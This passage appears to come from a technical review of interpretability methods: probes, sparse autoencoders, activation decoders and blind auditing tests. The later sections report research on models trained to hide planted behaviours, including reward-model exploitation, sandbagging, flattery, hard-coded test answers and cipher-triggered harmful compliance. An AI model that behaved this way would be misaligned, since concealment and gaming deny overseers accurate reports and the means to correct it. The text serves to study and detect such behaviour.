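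Vafa and colleagues applied a more general version of the test, the inductive bias probe, to Othello. They repeatedly gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a small number of examples, and looked at its predictions for other games. A network that relies on the board should meet two conditions:

- When two sequences of moves lead to the same board, it gives them the same label.
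- When they lead to different boards, its labels for them often differ.

The transformer scored 0.703 on the first condition and 0.624 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to play had not made the network rely more on the board. In four other types of network, training raised the first score but lowered the second.

The networks often treated boards with the same legal next moves as the same board. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it made mistakes, but the legal moves on its incorrect board often matched those on the real one. It seems to have kept as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move.

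This is consistent with the experiments on Othello-GPT, because a representation of the board can cause a network's moves without shaping what the network learns from new examples. Patching is more relevant to someone investigating a fixed classifier, because it tests the rule that the classifier follows now. The inductive bias probe is more useful to someone who plans to fine-tune the system and wants to know which concepts it will use.

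### Probes on unfamiliar data

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate true medical statements from false ones. The probes held up well when the writing style or medical specialty changed, but their AUC fell by 0.12 to 0.21 on statements from a different collection. This suggests that they had partly learned how each collection was put together.

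When a probe fails on new data, the network may still represent the concept. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one type of task did poorly on others, especially tasks with long answers. But a new probe trained on each type of task could still do well, so the information was still in the activations but encoded differently. An investigator needs some labelled cases from the new distribution to tell whether a concept is missing or encoded differently.

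*Legible Failures* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained a probe to detect a model's errors in matching people with facts from its prompt. Without retraining it, they then changed the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interfering information. In all six models, the probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did. It kept this advantage in five of the six when they made two of these changes together.

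*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) changed the data and the model at the same time. Its probes describe each input by comparing it with a fixed set of reference examples. When the researchers moved such a probe to a different model and a new set of mathematics problems, it scored 7.4 points higher than an ordinary probe tested on new problems but on its original model. The results for harmful content were less consistent across datasets.

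Ordinary probes can also work on models other than the one they were trained on. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to later models built from the same base. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but on XSTest the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.027.

Such a rotation could matter more for an ablation than for a probe. If the concept's direction has rotated by 35° and an investigator removes the old direction, about a third of the signal along the new one remains (sin² 35° ≈ 0.33). The network could still use that remaining signal, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that the network does not depend on the concept.

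## Searching the network for concepts no one has named

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought to label. Probes for wings, legs and colour would not have revealed that the insect classifier was using bubbles, and nobody would have trained a probe for bubbles unless they already suspected the classifier was using them. Several other methods search a network's activations for recurring patterns, or translate the activations into words, and the investigator works out afterwards what the results mean.

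### How a sparse autoencoder works

The simplest method is to take one activation at a time and look for what the inputs that raise it have in common. This usually fails because a single activation tends to rise for several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have activations. Each concept would then have its own direction, which is a pattern across many activations. These directions would overlap, but with little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

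A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply the method to language models. Researchers run the original network on a large collection of inputs and record its activations, h, at one layer. The autoencoder then processes each h in two steps:

1. The encoder calculates how strongly each entry in a large dictionary is present: z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c).
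2. The decoder adds the entries back together: ĥ = W_dec z + b.

Each entry is a feature, whose direction is one column of W_dec and whose strength is one of the numbers in z. ReLU turns negative strengths into zero, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which favors using few features at once, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers fix the length of each direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer.

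Suppose the network has only two activations and h = (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild h exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild h exactly on its own with a strength of 5, at a penalty of 5λ. If activations like these are common, training will favour a dictionary that contains this third direction. Researchers hope that a direction that earns its own entry in this way corresponds to something that recurs in the inputs, such as a tank.

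Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit and keep only the k largest strengths. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses this version to study a transformer trained on neural recordings.

The loss contains no labels, so nobody has to list the concepts in advance. But it doesn't measure whether a feature corresponds to anything a person would recognise, or whether the original network uses the feature.

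### Putting a name to a feature

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, an investigator collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. A large dictionary has too many features for people to do this by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels.

A label also needs a test on new inputs. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a second model to predict, from the label alone, how active the feature would be on new passages of text. They scored the labels by the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over 400 randomly chosen features.

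The choice of test inputs can decide the result. Suppose an investigator trains a sparse autoencoder on a photograph classifier and then runs 10,000 photographs through both. Feature 212 is active on 1,000 of them. The 20 photographs on which it is strongest all show tanks, so the investigator labels it "tank". A count over its whole range gives a different picture:

| Strength of feature 212 | Photographs | Show a tank | Show sunlight glinting off metal |
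|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 to 8 | 180 | 90 | 171 |
| Above 0, up to 4 | 800 | 80 | 720 |

"Tank" fits 190 of the 1,000 photographs, while "glinting metal" fits 911. Tanks ranked highest only because their large steel plates glint more than bicycles do.

Suppose that 5% of the other 9,000 photographs show tanks and 5% show glinting metal. If the investigator tests each label on 20 photographs from the top of the range and 20 on which the feature is inactive, both labels will be right about 39 times out of 40. If the 20 active photographs come from the whole range instead, "tank" will be right about 23 times and "glinting metal" about 37 times. The mistake would matter less if weak activations had little effect on the network's output, as is sometimes the case. Finding that out requires an intervention.

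### Splitting and absorption

A concept may be split across several features. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small language model. One dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, each for a different kind of base64 text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Neither dictionary is wrong, but an investigator who removes one of the three features and sees no change in behaviour can't conclude that the network doesn't use base64.

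Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), David Chanin and colleagues looked at features that seemed to detect a word's first letter. One was active on words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" has both. Using two separate features, each with a strength of 1, adds 2λ to the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations with a strength of √2, which adds about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can then use the "starts with S" feature for other words that start with S and leave it off for "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that when one concept is a special case of another, absorption lowers the penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect.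 They found absorption in every autoencoder they studied, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it.

A feature labelled "tank" might fail to activate for the most common type of tank. Its label could still be right every time the feature is active, so testing only those cases would miss this failure. The investigator also has to check the feature on varied photographs that people have labelled as showing tanks.

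### Dictionaries from other seeds and from random networks

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, Llama 3 8B, and varied only the random seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared between runs. A concept missing from one dictionary may therefore appear in another. A feature that appears in several dictionaries is less likely to be an accident of training, though it could still reflect a pattern in the data that the network never uses.

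A good label score doesn't even show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the features from the random networks got similar label scores, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about as well. Even a random network gives different activations for "cat" and "dog", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat" in it. The label "the word 'cat'" will then score well, although the feature reflects the text and not anything the network learned.

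Control tasks address much the same problem for probes, and the remedy here is similar. An investigator can train the same kind of autoencoder on a randomised copy of the network and give less weight to any feature that appears in both networks. Abstract features, which are active on many different words with a common meaning, are better evidence of learning than features for single words.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features the researchers had chosen. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the features. On real activations, autoencoders with one part left random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the concepts the network uses.

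### Known concepts and unknown ones

If dictionary features matched a network's concepts well, they should be good at detecting those concepts. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. Probes that used dictionary features did best on some tasks, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probing methods did not consistently improve results.

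Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result that same year when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. No single dictionary feature was enough to detect harmful intent. A probe that combined about 20 features fit the familiar data but did clearly worse on unfamiliar data. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

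Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that these comparisons test sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. Someone who already has labelled examples of harmful prompts should train a probe. Sparse autoencoders are useful for suggesting concepts to someone who doesn't know what to label, and a suggestion can help even if the feature behind it is a mediocre detector.

The reply is convincing about how to use the method, but the failures still matter, because absorption and misleading labels are harder to notice when nobody knows what the feature should have responded to. It is therefore sensible to treat a feature as a source of hypotheses. If feature 212 seems to respond to glinting metal, the investigator can collect labelled photographs of it, train an ordinary probe and intervene on the probe's direction, as for any other named concept.

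### A persona behind the bad advice

OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder in this way to explain a puzzling kind of generalisation. Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, sometimes answering that AI should enslave humans. The training examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "answer as a malicious character would".

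Working with GPT-4o, the OpenAI team searched for the concept that the model had learned:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on the model's activations from before the fine-tuning.
2. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompts and ranked the features by how much more active they had become.
3. They added or subtracted the features at the top of the ranking to find out which ones changed how often the model misbehaved.
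4. They read the passages on which those features were strongest.

The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model made misbehaviour rarer. It also became more active in models fine-tuned on bad advice about other subjects, such as health. In some cases its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, a level at which the researchers' tests detected no misbehaviour.

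This finding is persuasive because intervening on the direction had the predicted effect on behaviour, even if "toxic persona" is a poor label for the weaker activations. But the team knew something had gone wrong and had the model from before fine-tuning, so they could rank millions of features by how much each had changed. Someone with a single network and no sign of trouble would not have that ranking to start from.

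### Chess concepts that people lacked

A network may also have learned a concept that has no label. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to show that it represented many concepts chess players already had, such as the balance of material. They also split its activations into patterns without using labels, and could explain some but not others.

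Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) found a way to test such concepts without naming them. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept a concept only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it. To test whether it could be taught, they trained the earlier version on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.

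Four leading grandmasters took the last test. They first solved puzzles built around the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and finally tried new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

Teaching is a harder test than agreeing on a label, because the grandmasters had to apply what they learned to unfamiliar positions. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. A player could also find the right moves using a different rule from the network's, so the method shows that people can learn something from a direction, but not that they learn the same concept the network uses.

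### Reading activations as single words

Researchers can use a language model's existing vocabulary to name patterns in its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words.

A Jacobian is a table that gives, for each number at one point in a calculation, how much a tiny change in it would alter each number at a later point. The researchers calculate the Jacobian from a middle layer to the final layer, at the same position in the text and at every later one. They then average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

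softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

W_U is the network's final matrix, which turns activations into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. "Norm" rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make more likely, either immediately or later on. Averaging over many prompts removes the effects of any one context, leaving what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

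When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about an old painting, "orange" was the top word in several layers. They also had the model think of a sport, and "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. After they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby".

They also split the patterns for various concepts into a combination of at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore covers a small part of the activations, but the part that most affects what the model can report.

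This limits the lens's use for finding a learned rule. In one experiment, the model correctly continued a passage that called for an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word appeared when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, though the model had used the property both times. A classifier could likewise follow the rule "tank and sunny" without either word appearing. Because the lens finds mainly what a model can report, it is likely to miss many of the same things that asking the model would miss. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated methods.

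The lens can also identify only concepts with a single vocabulary entry, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network. Where it is readable, it is a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" that doesn't show how the concepts are connected. But reading a layer takes only one matrix multiplication, so an investigator can apply the lens to many inputs.

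### Decoders that answer in sentences

Other tools produce whole sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle's prompt contains one placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question in ordinary English. After the second layer, the researchers add the recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

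h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after those that produced the activations. Researchers can also insert into the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and ask what changed. Such a question lets an investigator search for a concept without suggesting one, although Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their oracles mainly on models with planted secrets.

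Huang and colleagues built an encoder that reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts for each word fragment. Their decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together to predict the next 16 fragments of web pages, then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about its users.

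To test it, they injected each of the 58 concepts from Lindsey's injection experiments while Llama read the message "Hi." They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concept. The decoder named the injected concept much more often than Llama did when asked about its own thoughts, although the decoder had never been trained on injections. When it was wrong, it answered "Aether" and "Energy" for "lightning", but for "dog" it answered that the assistant was thinking about the concept of a virtual assistant.

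An ordinary sparse autoencoder, a simpler method, also did well on this test. Its 16 dictionary entries closest to each injected pattern reliably included at least one related entry, and they included more directly relevant ones than those of the researchers' own encoder. An injected concept is unusually easy to read because it is a single strong pattern added to an almost empty message.

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser reads an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. As in a sparse autoencoder, training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is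 the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, but the bottleneck is text instead of a short list of features. The trained systems' reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and this method found a cause that nobody had named. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model seemed to treat small cues as signs that the user's first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

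### How a decoder can invent an answer

A decoder is a language model, so it can write a plausible answer that has no basis in the activations. It may draw on the question instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained question-answering decoders. When they asked one about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about how memorable a brand name was. Simple rewordings of the questions also raised or lowered the decoders' scores by about 10%.

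The decoder may also reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this makes such tools hard to evaluate, because a decoder that only reconstructs the text can score as well as one that reads the model's internal state.

One of Huang and colleagues' experiments shows the difficulty. They asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut", with instructions to use it but pretend otherwise. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to answer that it had used clever mathematics. Their decoders more often revealed the hint. But one typical decoder answer mentioned a "top-secret shortcut" and a recommendation to pretend, which closely follows the wording of the prompt, so the decoder may have recovered the instructions without detecting that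 Llama followed them. A better test would include prompts in which the hint is present but the model does not use it.

An investigator can guard against these errors by asking the same question about activations from an unrelated input. If the answer doesn't change, it came from the question. Another check, similar to the control for self-reports, is to compare the decoder's answer with that of an ordinary language model that receives only the surrounding text.

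Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked which of their natural-language autoencoder's claims about the input text were true. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for single claims were too noisy to rely on. Anyone could check these claims by reading the text, and the same patterns may not hold for claims about a model's rule.

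Interventions can test claims of that kind. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random pattern instead. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, it can't have worked just by making the word "odd" more likely. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

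With Huang and colleagues' decoder, an investigator can also look up the concepts behind an answer. When Llama refused harmful requests, its answers usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's output cited legal liability in about half the cases. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the strongest concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. That label also mentioned full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many prompts. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the concept is active on harmless requests.

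The evidence is better for an arithmetic mistake that Llama often makes, answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in more than 90% of cases. As a date, 9/11 comes after 9/9. Kevin Meng and colleagues had already found in 2024 that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected such errors.

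## Blind tests in which the concept was planted

Llama's confusion about dates came to light because it caused an obvious mistake. Concepts that cause no obvious mistake are easier to miss, and the concepts a method has found don't show how many it has missed. Experimenters can get around this by training a concept into a system, then giving the system to investigators who don't know what the concept is. Since the experimenters know, they can count how often each method finds the planted concept.

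### How to build the test

A blind test takes four steps:

1. Plant the concept. To plant a shortcut in a tank detector, for example, the experimenters could add a date stamp to every training photograph of a tank.
2. Confirm from the system's behaviour that it learned the concept. The detector should answer "yes" to most empty scenes with a date stamp and "no" to the same scenes without one.
3. Decide what the investigators may use, such as the training data, conversation with the system, its activations, or a copy from before the planting.
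4. Add clean systems, which had similar training without the planted concept, and don't tell the investigators which ones are clean.

The second step is necessary because planting can fail, and an investigator hasn't made a mistake by missing a concept the system never learned. The third step can determine the result. For example, the search that found the "toxic persona" feature needed a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

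Blind tests include clean systems to measure how often investigators raise false alarms. Suppose a test has 20 detectors with a planted shortcut and 20 clean ones. One investigator names the right shortcut in 16 of the planted detectors but also reports a shortcut in 12 of the clean ones. Another names the right shortcut in only 10 and raises one false alarm. If one detector in ten outside the test has a shortcut, then at these rates, among 1,000 detectors, the first investigator would correctly name 80 shortcuts and raise 540 false alarms, while the second would correctly name 50 and raise 45. Ignoring cases where an investigator names the wrong shortcut in a detector that has one, the first investigator's reports would be right about one time in eight and the second's about half the time.

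### Shortcuts that users don't suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image classifiers to test whether common explanation methods reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already suspect it. Their networks classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each added to the training images of a single class.

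To confirm that a network had learned a shortcut, the researchers took images that lacked the shortcut and that the network did not assign to the chosen class. They then added the shortcut and measured how often the network switched to that class. A network counted as having the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and class.

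The researchers tested saliency maps, concept activation vectors, and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on an answer. The saliency maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. The researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For one method on the dog photographs, the average similarity was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for clean ones. A highlighted tag was therefore no evidence that the network used it. Concept activation vectors were less prone to false alarms but, like other probes, they can test only named concepts. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and concept activation vectors were also poor at detecting it.

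In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The median ratings were as follows:

| Explanation shown | Clean network, no warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
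| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the network with the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. The median ratings are slightly more favourable to the methods, because people given saliency maps or concept scores doubted the network with the shortcut more than the clean one. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and people can have vague doubts about a network without having found the shortcut.

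*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues' figures are partly consistent with this. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four saliency methods gave quite different maps for clean networks and networks with the shortcut (a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39). An investigator would need a clean network for comparison to notice the difference, and would still have to work out what caused it.

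### Triggers that people had to recognise

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier, each linking a trigger to a wrong label. Some triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the image as "bullfrog". Others changed the style of the whole image, such as making it look like jellybeans. The remaining four were ordinary objects. For example, the researchers took some training photographs that happened to contain a fork and relabelled them "cicada", and the network learned to apply that label to images containing forks.

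On new images, trojans triggered by pasted pictures worked 92% to 98% of the time and those triggered by styles 82% to 100%, but those triggered by ordinary objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

The researchers first gave 16 saliency methods images that contained a pasted trigger. Most located the trigger little better, if at all, than a simple program that marks edges. The researchers then tried nine methods that need no images of the trigger. These methods construct images that push the network towards a chosen answer, and those images are meant to resemble the trigger.

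A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all of them. For each trojan, participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method brought average accuracy above 50%. The group that saw images from all the methods did best, though the difference could be due to chance. No method worked for the style triggers. Images designed to activate neurons inside the network were less helpful than images designed to produce the wrong answer.

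These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work for an investigator, who would have to think of the trigger without a list of options. The questions were also written on the assumption that a trigger existed, so they could not measure false alarms.

### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind test with a language model and teams of people. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Its scores have biases that a language model can exploit to get high scores for answers people would not prefer. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do this and to conceal it. The planted concept was therefore a general aim behind many separate habits.

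*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three detected it. This is encouraging because the aim was concealed, but three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to determine how much of the success came from searching training data, questioning the model or inspecting its features. The same people can't take part again once they know the answer.

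Investigators did worse in a later game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained models to "sandbag", which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability, and a second team tried to identify these models. None of ten methods, including questioning, probes and further training, identified them reliably.

In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents to make such tests repeatable. An agent can start each investigation with no memory of the last one, so researchers can give it the same model many times with different tools.

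### AuditBench

AuditBench extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

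Many of the models readily described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again using two methods. One trained the models only on answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised answers that revealed it. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of concealing gave four models for each behaviour. In tests on 50 scenarios per model, every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

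The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tools did not require access to the tested model's activations. They used a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Success rose to 58.0% when the tested model had to continue pieces of raw text, 53.2% when it had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% when its answer had to begin with chosen words. The same techniques worked no better than conversation when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

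There were five tools that used activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to the activations of an earlier layer. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Change in success from internal tools (percentage points) |
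|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good answers only | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Good answers only | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

One tool, steering the models towards honesty, lowers these averages. It reduced overall success to 22.3% because steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent investigated these false admissions. The other four internal tools averaged about 3 points above conversation alone, a small improvement that was far below that of the best prompting tools.

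Which tools helped depended on the planted behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with two of the prompting tools. No internal tool helped with the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers. But when these models had to write the user's next message, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated such users.

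A tool can also supply good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. The scores therefore measure each tool as used by one particular agent, and a more capable agent might get more from the same features.

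The test allows ten guesses, so an investigator who knew the list of 14 behaviours but nothing about the model could name any ten and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with the best tool. The test therefore works only with investigators who don't know the list, which may exclude future models trained on text about AuditBench. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms on models without one.

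### Training a model to report what it learned

Many of the AuditBench models could describe their behaviours until the researchers trained them not to. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to restore and strengthen this ability with a small set of additional weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune hundreds of copies of one language model, each with a known behaviour.
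2. Write a first-person description of each behaviour.
3. Train a single set of additional weights, the introspection adapter, so that each copy gives its own description when asked about unusual behaviour.
4. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask it the same kind of question.

In the third step, training minimises the average of

−log p(yᵢ | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change to its weights that planted behaviour i, A is the adapter, x is the question and yᵢ is the correct description. This training changes only A. Since the adapter and the questions are the same for every copy, the adapter can produce the right description for each copy only by using Δᵢ. The reports are therefore based on what fine-tuning changed, though Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

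They then trained the adapter further with preference optimisation to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones. The ability seems to be largely present already, since adding just one fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions in a 14-billion-parameter model.

On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for continuing raw text, so the adapter's lead over the best prompting tool may be as small as one percentage point. The adapter also requires access to the model's weights, so someone who can only converse with a system cannot use it.

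The adapter was more impressive on models unlike those it had been trained on. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, while behaving normally in plain English. With five guesses per run, the adapter identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of runs, and at least once for seven of the nine models, but its guesses never mentioned the cipher.

On a replica of the model from Anthropic's auditing game, the adapter's answers to 100 questions revealed 16 of 52 planted habits, compared with 2 without the adapter. But they never mentioned the planted concept that connected the habits, which was the aim of getting high scores from the reward model. An investigator would have had to infer that aim from a partial list of its effects.

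False alarms are the method's main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a model has none of the behaviours used to train the adapter, it often reports one of them anyway. In a related test with the adapter, the UK AI Security Institute's two sandbagging models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, but AuditBench models, which don't sandbag, also did so in 15.8%. That is a real difference where ten earlier methods had failed. But if one model in ten sandbagged, a single answer reporting it would be right only about 19% of the time. Asking many questions would help only if the investigator knew how often comparable models without the behaviour report it.

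### Whether planted concepts resemble natural ones

All these tests used concepts that researchers had chosen and trained into a system shortly before the investigation. Concepts that a system acquires by accident during its full training may be easier or harder to find, and there is evidence for both.

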